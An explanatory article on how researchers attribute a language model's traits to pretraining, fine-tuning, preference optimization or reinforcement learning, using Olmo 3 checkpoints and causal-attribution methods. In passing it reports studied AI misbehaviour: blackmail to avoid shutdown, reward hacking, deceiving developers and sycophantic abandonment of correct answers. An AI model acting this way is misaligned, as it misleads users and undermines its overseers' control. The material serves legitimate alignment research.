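# Attributing a Language Model's Trait to Pretraining, Supervised Fine-Tuning or Reinforcement Learning

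## Training stages, checkpoints and traits

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behavior depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. Developers train a model in stages, each with its own data and measure of success. People who study finished models often attribute a trait, meaning a stable tendency in behavior, to one stage. For example, they may attribute sycophancy to training on human preferences, or a willingness to blackmail to reinforcement learning. Testing such a claim requires knowing what each stage does to a model and what the model was like before that stage.

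The order of the stages has become fairly standard. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference alignment, to which some developers add a mid-training phase and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has all five. The smaller size, with 7 billion parameters, is well below the commercial frontier, but Ai2 published the data for every stage and the model as it was at the end of each. The example here is Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the version Ai2 built for ordinary chat.

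### What each stage trains on

Pretraining comes first and takes over 90% of the computing. The model works through text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training pushes down the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for the parameters and x_t for the token at position t. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the text that was actually there. Nothing in the formula separates true text from false or kind text from cruel, so a forum quarrel counts for as much, token for token, as a textbook.

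*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 76% of it and academic PDFs 14%, and the rest is code, mathematics and a little Wikipedia. People wrote most of this text, although a web crawl that runs to the end of 2024 will include some machine-written text. The developers' choices already matter at this stage. The Ai2 team sorted web pages by topic and quality score, discarded the worst, repeated the best up to seven times, and gave science and software a larger share than they have on the open web.

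Mid-training uses the same objective as pretraining but different data. Olmo 3's mid-training mix contains 100 billion tokens, about a third of them from web pages and PDFs. Most of the rest is synthetic, mainly text that other language models wrote or rewrote, such as worked math problems and quiz questions made from Reddit threads. About 14% of the mix is instruction-and-response examples and "thinking traces", in which a model reasons step by step before answering. During this stage, the 7B model's composite math score rose from 23.5 to 59.8. The model then trained on another 50 billion tokens, two-thirds of them from the mid-training mix again, to learn to handle long documents.

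The result is the base model, the starting point for post-training. Olmo 3's base model has already been trained on examples of an assistant following instructions. Some of these come from Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 project that also supplies prompts for later stages. A trait in a base model may therefore come partly from other assistants as well as from human writing.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with chosen responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining but is usually counted over the response alone, so the model learns to imitate the demonstrator's responses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, credits pretraining with knowledge and SFT with form. The SFT set for Olmo 3 7B Instruct has about 2.15 million prompts. Many came from people, including about 302,000 from WildChat, a collection of real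 conversations with chatbots. Most of the responses came from models. Ettinger and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in older data with answers from GPT-4.1, and they used several OpenAI models to generate demonstrations of tool use.

Preference optimization needs two responses to each prompt, one of them marked as better. In Olmo 3, other models wrote the responses, and either a rule of thumb or another model ranked them, although descriptions of this stage often assume that people do the ranking. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the roughly 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from those written by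 a pool of 23 open models. The last 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It gives each response y an implicit reward

r(y) = β ln( π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where π_θ(y) is the probability of the response under the model in training, π_ref(y) its probability under a frozen copy from the start of the stage, and β a constant that sets the strength of the update. The loss for a pair is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with σ the logistic function, and it depends only on the gap between the two rewards. The chosen response need not be good, as long as it is better than its partner. Ettinger and colleagues saw the consequence in a reasoning version of the 7B model. More SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

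In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own training text. The procedure samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, and shifts the parameters so that responses scoring above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. Each sampled response is called a rollout, and data that comes from the model's current state is called on-policy. In practice, Olmo 3's rollouts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, because generation does not pause for every update. Only the prompts (about 172,000) and the scoring come from outside this loop. Programs compare math answers with a reference, run code against test cases, and check whether responses obeyed constraints in the prompt. For general chat, a judge model, Qwen3-32B, gives a grade between 0 and 1. Qwen3-32B also wrote many of the preferred responses for DPO, so its preferences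 can influence the model through both DPO and RL.

RL of this kind depends on the training that came before it. *What Broke & Why* says that the method reshapes attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce an attempt that never occurs.

### Checkpoints and lineages

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints so they can recover from crashes and compare versions of the model, and a researcher can load one and test it like any finished model. Some checkpoints also include the optimizer's state, the running averages that help set the size of the next update, which is needed to resume a run exactly. A single stage can have many checkpoints. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun of the later stages of OLMo 2 1B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, with a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in mid-training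 and SFT, every 500 in DPO and every 200 steps in RL.

The sequence of checkpoints from a base model to a released model is called a lineage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists four checkpoints for Olmo 3 7B Instruct: the base model, the checkpoints after SFT and DPO, and the final model after RL. The model card for Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* lists the same four. Both leave out a step. Ettinger and colleagues started the Instruct model's SFT from the SFT checkpoint of a sister model, Olmo 3 7B Think, rather than from the base model. The Think checkpoint had already trained on about 2.27 million examples with long thinking traces, most of them generated by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Starting there raised average scores by 3.3 points in a trial run, and the resulting checkpoints gave succinct answers with no visible thinking. Differences between the base model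 and the Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore can't all be attributed to the Instruct data, because the Think data also contributed.

A model's checkpoints also don't always form a single sequence. Ai2 made its final Think SFT checkpoint by averaging the parameters of two runs with different learning rates. For the Instruct model, it ran RL from two different DPO checkpoints and chose between the results based on benchmark scores, response length and a "vibe test", in which staff qualitatively assessed answers to a set of questions. Selecting a model this way can favor a trait that no training objective rewarded.

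Outsiders can see all this because Ai2 published it. With closed models, such as the recent GPT and Claude series, they can use only the final version, through an app or an API, and have neither the earlier checkpoints nor the training data. To explain where a closed model's trait came from, they have to rely on what its developer discloses or on analogy with models like Olmo. Developers of open-weight models publish the final parameters and often little else. Alibaba released no base model for Qwen 3 32B, for instance, so nobody outside the company can test what that model was like before post-training. Tülu 3 is well documented, but it builds on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining corpus is not public.

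### Traits as measurements

"Sycophantic" can describe different behaviors, so comparing checkpoints requires a score based on a stated set of prompts and a rule for counting responses. Blank and colleagues measure what they call sycophantic agreement. They ask the model a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. After the model answers correctly, a simulated user objects, for example by insisting that the answer is wrong and that the model should admit it. The score is the share of cases in which the model drops its correct answer. The test uses 1,000 questions that every model in the study initially answers correctly, and averages over 11 wordings of the objection, some more forceful than others. Olmo 3 7B scored 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO.

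Yang and colleagues also measured sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B after SFT on three other benchmarks. On math and medical questions, with rebuttals that escalate from simple disagreement to invoking citations, the model gave up correct answers 60.5% of the time. It sided with the user's stated opinions on politics, philosophy and language technology 79.6% of the time. On a personal advice benchmark, which counts responses that validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise, it scored 83.9%. The model after SFT is therefore 12% or 84% sycophantic depending on the test, and there is no reason to call either the true figure. A finding that a training stage raised sycophancy on one benchmark may not hold on another.

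### Why the origin of a trait matters

Developers who want to change a trait need to know which stage produced it, partly because the stages differ greatly in the time and computation they take. Pretraining and mid-training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 processors. A full set of trial runs for its DPO stage took about 18 hours, at 64 processors per run. A developer who blames the wrong stage may rebuild a corpus unnecessarily, or keep adjusting preference data when the trait comes from an earlier stage. Two studies of sycophancy in Olmo 3 models point to different stages. Blank and colleagues trace much of the sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B to the choice of models that wrote the preference pairs, which a developer could change in an afternoon. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is mostly in place by the end of SFT and that prevention has to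 begin with the selection of pretraining and instruction data.

Earlier checkpoints can help an auditor, who examines a model for hazards, find behaviors that are hard to detect in the final model. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended behaviors across the DPO and RL checkpoints of Tülu 3 models, which had picked them up from their SFT data. Some grew stronger and some weaker, in no pattern that the researchers could predict, but they generally did not disappear. A low score on the final model may therefore mean that later training weakened a behavior without removing it, in which case the SFT checkpoint is the better place to look. Traits that first arise in RL have to be looked for in later checkpoints, because a clean SFT checkpoint does not rule them out.

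Origin also serves as a premise in arguments about what a model is disposed to do. Suppose that a model, in a test, threatens to reveal an engineer's secret unless the engineer cancels its shutdown. Perhaps it is continuing a kind of story that its pretraining text contains in quantity, in which case the threats should become rarer as the scene looks less like fiction. Or perhaps RL rewarded finishing tasks by whatever means worked, and then more RL of the same kind could be expected to make things worse. The transcript alone does not decide between these. Judgments of responsibility can depend on origin too. Yang and colleagues argue that if sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and SFT, the blame shifts from users and their preferences to the developers who selected the data. (In Olmo 3 the argument has less to overturn, since Ai2's recipe for the preference pairs relied on models and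 heuristics to rank the responses.)

All of these uses require separating the contributions of the stages, which is hard because each stage starts from the parameters the last one left and changes them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that one therefore cannot distinguish the effect of the current stage from inherited effects by studying a single training sequence. They used SFT on survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans to produce eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from one that never sided with the Democratic majority to one that nearly always did, and then put each version through a further stage. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mix of answers brought all eleven close to neutral, while DPO on an even mix left them near where they had started. A partisan leaning in a model fresh from DPO may thus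 be one that DPO failed to remove. Whether DPO then counts as a source of the leaning depends on what it means for a stage to have instilled a trait.

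## What it means for a stage to have instilled a trait

"This stage instilled the trait" can mean at least five different things, so two people could agree on every measurement in the experiment by Liu and colleagues and still disagree about whether DPO was a source of the models' partisan leanings.

### Five meanings

In the simplest sense, a stage instilled a trait if the trait's score first passed a stated threshold during that stage. A set of checkpoints is enough to test this, but the answer can depend on the threshold. Blank and colleagues measured sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B at 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. With a threshold of 10%, the trait appeared by the end of SFT, but with a threshold of 20%, it appeared during DPO.

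The but-for effect of a stage S is the final model's score for the trait minus the score it would have had without S. The stage where a trait first appears can have little or no but-for effect if a later stage would have produced the trait anyway. Suppose SFT teaches a model to flatter users, and RL then rewards flattery so heavily that the model would have ended up just as flattering after a neutral SFT stage. The but-for effect of SFT is then zero, even though flattery first appeared during SFT.

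Sufficiency means that S alone produces the trait from a neutral starting model. A stage can have a large but-for effect without being sufficient. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found an example involving a skill rather than a trait, in which RL made a large difference only to models that had already seen a little relevant data in pretraining. They trained 100-million-parameter models on synthetic arithmetic word problems and varied how much of the pretraining text used a particular setting, such as a zoo or a school. Pretraining problems in that setting needed only two operations. Every model then went through the same RL, in which half the problems used the setting and some needed 20 operations. When the setting made up none of the pretraining data, or 0.1% of it, RL failed to transfer the models' skill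 to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on the hardest problems, raising the share solved at least once in 128 attempts by up to 60%.

A stage is the source of a trait's content if the pattern was in that stage's data, even if the data only described the pattern and didn't demonstrate it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored but contain no examples of it. Their preliminary results showed that such documents could make the behavior either more or less common.

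A stage can supply the content of a trait and still make the final model show that trait less. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on corpora with different content about AI. The trait score was the share of two-option scenarios in which the model, addressed as an AI assistant, chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs, about 1% of the training text, raised the base model's score from 45% to 51%. After identical SFT and DPO, however, the model trained on those documents scored lower than the one trained without them. The researchers suggest that early exposure to a bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. They trained only one model per condition, so chance may explain some of the difference. If the result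 holds, the misaligned content came from pretraining, and its but-for effect was to reduce misalignment in the final model.

Stage S has leverage over a trait if changing S in the next training run would remove the trait. The change may add something that S never contained, so a stage that played no part in a trait's history can still have leverage over it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced Claude's blackmail in tests largely to expectations formed in pretraining, and reduced it with later training. Similarly, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006, first published 1974) pointed out in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that differences in a trait can be entirely genetic in a population and still disappear after a simple change of environment. For example, some inborn errors of metabolism can be treated with a change of diet.

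### With and without a stage

Of the five, the but-for effect is the one that retraining experiments try to measure. If Y is the final model's trait score, then

but-for effect of S = Y(with S) − Y(without S).

Researchers can measure Y(with S) on the existing model, but measuring Y(without S) usually requires a model that nobody has built. "Without S" can also describe several different models.

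One reading is that training goes straight from the stage before S to the stage after it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) adopt this reading in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* and estimate the effect without retraining. But skipping a stage removes more than its content. A model that skipped SFT may not answer questions in a recognizable form, so it could score low on sycophancy just because it gives few answers. Another option is to replace S's data with neutral data and keep the number of updates the same. A third is to run S with other content, perhaps chosen to teach the opposite behavior.

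The choice of comparison can more than double the measured effect. For one model, Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to remove most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent nonhumans, and replaced it with other documents from the same corpus. This lowered the base model's misalignment score from 45% to 31%. For another model, they removed nothing and added synthetic documents in which AIs behave well under pressure, which made up about 1% of the text. This lowered the score from 45% to 9%. Ordinary web text about AI therefore adds 14 points compared with a corpus that hardly mentions AI, and 36 points compared with one that includes examples of AIs behaving well.

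The added documents covered the same scenarios as the test questions, which could explain part of the larger effect. But on a separate set of questions with no matching documents, the corresponding differences were still 18 and 34 points. The good examples also still had an effect after post-training. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model scored 34% and the model with good examples scored 9%.

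One way to decide whether a stage instilled a trait is to ask whether the model would lack the trait if that stage had been skipped. For pretraining, the answer is true but unhelpful. A network that has had no pretraining holds little more than random numbers and produces gibberish, so it can't flatter or threaten anyone. By this test, pretraining accounts for all of a model's sycophancy, and equally for all of its honesty and its ability to write French. When people say that a trait comes from pretraining, they usually mean that the model would have behaved differently after pretraining on different text.

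Philosophers call such claims contrastive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* distinguishes three forms. The contrast may be in the effect (c causes e rather than e*), in the cause (c rather than c* causes e), or in both, a version Jonathan Schaffer defended in 2005. The last form is the most useful for claims about training, because the speaker must name both the alternative data and the alternative score. For example, pretraining on ordinary web text rather than on text with most mentions of AI removed caused a misalignment score of 45% rather than 31%.

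A causal claim can lack a definite meaning if its contrast is vague. *Causation and contrast classes* argues that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all of the alternatives considered stand in the right relation to the alternative outcomes or none do. The pretraining experiment fails that condition if the alternative is "some other text about AI", because good examples lowered the base model's score and bad examples raised it. There is no single answer to whether ordinary web text made the model more misaligned than other text would have until someone specifies the other text.

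### Two causes that interact

Specifying the contrast is not enough when several stages matter at once. In an invented example, a developer trains models with all four combinations of two factors. P is whether pretraining includes many stories about villainous AIs or the same amount of other fiction. R is whether RL rewards reaching goals by any means or only by permitted ones. The trait is blackmail, measured as a rate over a set of test scenarios. The table gives two sets of possible results, one in which the factors strengthen each other's effects and one in which either alone would produce almost the full effect.

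| Stories (P) | Reward (R) | Blackmail rate, reinforcing factors | Blackmail rate, redundant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 2% | 2% |
| yes | no | 5% | 38% |
| no | yes | 10% | 38% |
| yes | yes | 40% | 40% |

For the reinforcing factors, the but-for effect of P is 40 − 10 = 30 points, and that of R is 40 − 5 = 35 points. These sum to 65 points, but the rate rose by only 38, from 2% to 40%. P alone adds 3 points and R alone adds 8, so the other 27 appear only when both are present, and the sum counts them twice because each but-for effect includes them.

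Adding the factors one at a time avoids the double counting, but the result then depends on the order. If P is added first, it gets 3 points and R gets 35. If R is added first, it gets 8 and P gets 30. Comparing checkpoints from a single lineage always adds P first, because pretraining comes before RL. Suppose RL with the milder reward doesn't change the blackmail rate. The checkpoint before RL then scores 5% and the final model 40%, so RL appears to be responsible for nearly the whole trait. But leaving the villainous stories out of pretraining, while keeping the harsh reward, would have prevented three-quarters of the blackmail.

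The amount of interaction also depends on the scale. P alone multiplies the blackmail rate by 2.5 and R alone multiplies it by 5, so if the two simply multiplied, the combined rate would be 25%. A developer who saw 25% could report no interaction in terms of ratios and an interaction of 12 points in terms of differences, and be right both times. (At 40% there is an interaction on either scale.)

When factors are redundant, the but-for effects mislead in the other direction. Removing either P or R lowers the rate only from 40% to 38%, although either one alone raises it from 2% to 38% and removing both would lower it by 38 points. A developer who tested the factors separately might conclude that neither matters much. Something like this could happen in real training when the same influence enters at two stages, as Qwen3-32B's does in Olmo 3. Removing it from DPO alone or RL alone might change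 little if the other stage teaches the same preferences.

### The case against percentage shares

Lewontin argued that dividing an effect into percentages has no meaning when its causes interact. Results like these therefore can't be summed up by saying that a trait is, for instance, 70% pretraining and 30% RL. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. If one man lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, comparing the volume of bricks with the volume of mortar would be absurd. In such cases, he wrote, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to the causes of a single event. Similarly, the 27 points in the example exist because both the stories and the reward were present, and nothing else about the training determines how many points are due to each.

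Geneticists got around the problem with the analysis of variance. They divided the variation in height across a population into genetic and environmental parts, instead of dividing one person's height. Lewontin objected that this replaces the original question with a different one, and that the answer holds only for the population in the study.

The same objection applies to surveys that ask which stage explains the differences between many language models. Suppose a large set of models has the reinforcing factors from the table, with half having P and, independently, half having R. P then accounts for 30% of the variance in blackmail rates, R for 50% and the interaction for 20%. Now suppose the harsh reward becomes popular and 90% of models have R. P's share of the variance rises to 76% and R's falls to 17%. The four blackmail rates and the way training affects a model haven't changed, and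 R explains less of the variation only because few models now lack it.

The difficulty would go away if the effects added, since P would then make the same difference with or without R. Lewontin warned against assuming this for simplicity, or because a study found little interaction in the narrow range of conditions it covered. He thought researchers should study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. He considered that impossible for complex human traits, because nobody can put the same genotype through a variety of environments.

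Model developers are better placed because, with enough computing, they could produce a norm of reaction, which is what the four rates in each column above amount to. However, the computing required rises quickly. Each of the base models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI training, and testing every combination of five yes-or-no factors would take 32 final models. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's examples for not clearly distinguishing effects from measurable factors, which obscures how hard it is to infer causes from observed differences. A training experiment has an advantage here too, because the experimenter chose the factor and knows exactly what it was.

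In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished how much each cause contributed to an outcome from how much difference each one made. In Newtonian physics, it can be possible to say how much each cause contributed, because gravity and an electric field each exert their own force on a particle and the two forces add up to the total. Genes and environment do not each supply a certain number of inches of height in that way.

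We can't divide a trait among training stages by dividing up the change in the parameters. The changes from each stage add up exactly to the total change, but the trait score is not a simple sum over parameters, so a change that has little effect from one starting point can have a large effect from another. The changes RL makes also depend on where pretraining left the parameters.

*Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* argues that the philosophical literature on causation has mixed up these two concepts, and stays neutral on which is the right one to study. They need separating when factors are redundant, as in the table, where the stories and the reward both plausibly contributed to the blackmail, but neither made more than 2 points of difference when the other was present.

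### Contrasts, Shapley values and degrees of responsibility

Lewontin's argument applies to dividing one outcome among its causes, not to comparing two outcomes. With the harsh reward, replacing other fiction with villainous stories raises the blackmail rate from 10% to 40%. With the milder reward, it raises the rate from 2% to 5%. Neither comparison depends on how common such stories are in other companies' corpora. A developer deciding whether to filter the stories out needs only the comparison that matches the RL they plan to run. But no set of such comparisons can settle whether the trait came "mainly" from pretraining. And when two factors are redundant, a developer will miss their effect unless they change both at once.

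People who want shares that add up can still adopt a convention. The best known is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It averages the amount each member adds over every order in which the group could have formed. In the reinforcing case, P adds 3 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is (3 + 30)/2 = 16.5 points. R's is (8 + 35)/2 = 21.5, and the two add up to 38. The redundant factors get 19 points each, which is more sensible than 2.

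The rule is the only one that always distributes the whole total, treats interchangeable members alike, gives nothing to a member that never adds anything, and gives consistent results when two games are combined into one. These are reasonable requirements for sharing out money. They require the 27 points that need both P and R to be split equally, 13.5 each, but nothing about how models learn makes that split correct. The resulting shares also don't predict the effect of an intervention. The rule credits P with 16.5 points, but removing P lowers the blackmail rate by 30 points if R is present and by 3 if it is not.

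Shapley values also depend on how one divides training into stages. Suppose that RL runs in two phases and that the harsh reward changes the model's behavior only if both phases use it. If each phase counts as a separate contributor, P's value drops from 16.5 to 12 points, and each phase gets 13, for an RL total of 26. RL's share of the blackmail rises from 57% to 68%, though no model has changed. Developers draw the lines between pretraining and mid-training, or between rounds of SFT, partly for convenience, so it is hard to treat a share that depends on those lines as a fact about the model.

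Another reply handles redundant causes by assigning degrees of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter's degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. A plain but-for test would find that no single voter affected who won 11–0. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) applies the definition to a forest fire with two possible causes, lightning and an arsonist's match. If either would have been enough to start the fire, each has a degree of 1/2, and if the fire needed both, each has a degree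 of 1.

The definition applies to outcomes that either happen or don't, so a blackmail rate needs a cutoff. If a model counts as a blackmailer above 20%, each redundant factor has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and each reinforcing factor has a degree of 1. These degrees can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares. They also depend on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 8%, the reward still has a degree of 1 in the reinforcing case, but the stories drop to 0, because the reward alone is enough to exceed the cutoff and the stories alone are not. Halpern calls the definition "admittedly a naive" one and considers alternatives, such as weighting some causes more heavily or making responsibility decrease faster as N grows.

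Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility and make it depend on what the agent knew. In their example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have none, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. By analogy, a developer whose data instilled a trait may deserve little blame if they had no reason to expect it. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what someone should have known than about what they did know.

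Degrees of responsibility also depend on which events the causal model includes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the causal model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy each have a degree of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw is not a cause. Suzy's degree is then 1, or 1/2 if the analyst excludes the case in which Billy throws and misses.

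The earlier story about flattery has the same structure, with SFT as Suzy and RL as Billy. The two stages would look equivalent in a record of only the training stages and the final score. Adding the score after SFT could show that the model was already as flattering as it would ever be. Halpern accepts that there is not necessarily a right causal model, and counts it as an advantage that people then have to argue about which one better describes the world. Checkpoints saved between a language model's training stages can settle part of that argument.

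## Comparing checkpoints before and after each stage

The most common way to trace a trait is to give every checkpoint in a lineage the same test. A researcher fixes the prompts and the scoring rule, runs the test on the base model and on the checkpoint from the end of each later stage, and credits each change in the score to the stage in between. If s_k is the score after stage k, the change credited to that stage is

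Δ_k = s_k − s_(k−1).

The method requires no training, so anyone who can run the published checkpoints can use it. For example, Yang and colleagues tested how often Olmo 3 7B sides with opinions that the user has stated. The rate was 71.6% for the base model, 79.6% after SFT, 81.8% after DPO and 93.5% after RL. The method therefore attributes 8.0 points to SFT, 2.2 to DPO and 11.7 to RL. These sum to the total rise of 21.9 points, but they would do so whatever each stage had done, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once.

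This comparison shows when the trait first passed a given threshold and how much the score changed during each stage. It does not give a stage's but-for effect, because each Δ compares successive versions of one model rather than final models trained with and without that stage. Olmo 3 gained 8 points during SFT, but it might have gained them during RL if SFT had been skipped.

Even a large change between checkpoints is weak evidence of which part of a stage caused it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that the OLMo 2 7B base model failed to recall information from the prompt in 194 of 400 cases. Failures fell to 58 after SFT and hardly changed after that. But SFT changes the data, the prompt format and the tokens that count toward the loss all at once, so the paper treats such comparisons as observational and does not credit the improvement to any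 one training objective.

### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Researchers have used the method most on sycophancy, where the debate about its origins is older than most of the open checkpoints. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the debate began. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RL from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy, although some of OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

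Outsiders could not settle the matter because both companies' models were closed. Some suspected at the time that the model Perez's team tested before RL had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, and so was not really a base model. Open lineages remove most of that uncertainty because their developers publish what each checkpoint was trained on. Yet in 2026, several studies of open models again traced sycophancy to different stages.

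Yang and colleagues argue that preference optimization plays a secondary role. Besides Olmo 3 7B, they tested Tülu 3 8B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B. On all three benchmarks, each model's SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as its checkpoint after preference optimization. Preference optimization raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

The 92% figure is less decisive than it looks because it is a ratio of raw scores, which depends on where the scale starts. On the opinion benchmark, a model that ignored the user and picked a side at random would score 50%. Tülu 3 8B scored 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO, a ratio of 92%, but measured from 50%, the SFT checkpoint was only 83% of the way to the DPO score. The Olmo 3 base model already scores 88% as high as the DPO checkpoint on this benchmark. The ratio also leaves out RL, which changed Olmo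 3's opinion score more than any other stage. Measured from 50%, its SFT checkpoint was 68% of the way to the final model's score.

On a different test, the same two checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B are far apart. The rates at which Blank and colleagues saw the model drop correct answers, 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, make the SFT checkpoint only 38% as sycophantic as the DPO checkpoint. The rate then held steady through RL. (They did not report a score for the base model, so their result says nothing about what pretraining contributed.)

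Leaving out a checkpoint can reverse the apparent direction of a stage's effect. On Yang and colleagues' test of factual answers, SmolLM3 gave up correct answers 65.9% of the time as a base model, 24.5% at the end of mid-training and 53.4% after SFT. Compared with the mid-training checkpoint, SFT more than doubled the rate, but comparing only the base and SFT checkpoints would suggest that SFT made the model less sycophantic.

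### Firmness and pressure

Tests of factual answers like these count how often a model changes its answer, which depends both on how much the user influenced the model and on how sure the model was to begin with. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately. They gave models multiple-choice questions, once bare and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Both prompts stopped just before the model's answer, where the researchers read off the probability of each letter. Write a for the model's answer to the bare question, x for the option that the user suggests and s for the suggestion. Then

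gap₀ = log p(a) − log p(x), on the bare question,

gap(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(x | s), after the suggestion,

push = gap₀ − gap(s).

The first gap, gap₀, measures how far the model's own answer leads the suggested answer, x. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A flip occurs when x becomes the model's top answer, which requires a push at least as large as gap₀.

Suppose a question has two options, and a base model favors the right one with a gap of 1.5, or a probability of 82%. A suggestion with a push of 2 lowers the gap to −0.5 and the probability to 38%, so the model switches to the wrong one. A post-trained model with a gap of 5 starts at 99.3%, and the same push lowers it only to 95%, so it keeps its answer. The table extends this invented example to five questions.

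| Model | Gaps on five questions | Push | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 4 | 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Post-trained | 1.5, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 2 | 1 of 5 |
| Post-trained, more easily influenced | 1.5, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 3.5 | 1 of 5 |

Post-training cut sycophancy by two-thirds in both cases, as measured by flips. But the user's claim has exactly as much weight in the second-row model as in the base model, and nearly twice as much in the third-row model.

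Something close to the second row happens in real models. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and Mistral. Post-training made the typical lead of a model's answer over its second choice 2 to 20 times larger, while accuracy on MMLU changed by only a few points. As a result, when a suggestion came before the question, post-trained models changed their answers less often than their base models, even though the suggestion shifted their preferences no less.

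Yao and colleagues also varied who made the suggestion. Every base model gave more weight to some speakers than to others, for instance to a professor over a stranger who is almost always wrong. The researchers ran ten such comparisons on each base model and its released descendant, and the two models ranked the suggestions the same way in 196 of 200 cases. The researchers conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, which fits other work that finds an internal direction for sycophancy early in pretraining.

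But much of what they measured in base models may be repetition rather than deference, since a letter that has just appeared in the text becomes more likely to appear again. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, yet it had between 50% and 100% of the effect of a professor's statement. Beyond this effect, a professor's view or the user's own added only about one unit of log-odds in the base models. Post-training raised that to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama 3.1 lineages.

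In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) split sycophancy in much the same way and tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They too found that instruction tuning mainly made models firmer. Its overall effect depended on model size. Small models could become less robust than their base versions, while large ones usually became more robust.

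De Marez and colleagues also point out a problem with measuring the push in log-odds. If post-training only doubled every log-odds value, each push would double too, even though the user's claim would have the same influence relative to the model's baseline preference. They therefore repeated the analysis with each push divided by the spread of the model's baseline margins. Part of the increase that Yao and colleagues saw in the weight of professors and users may come from this kind of scaling, since the same models' leads grew as well.

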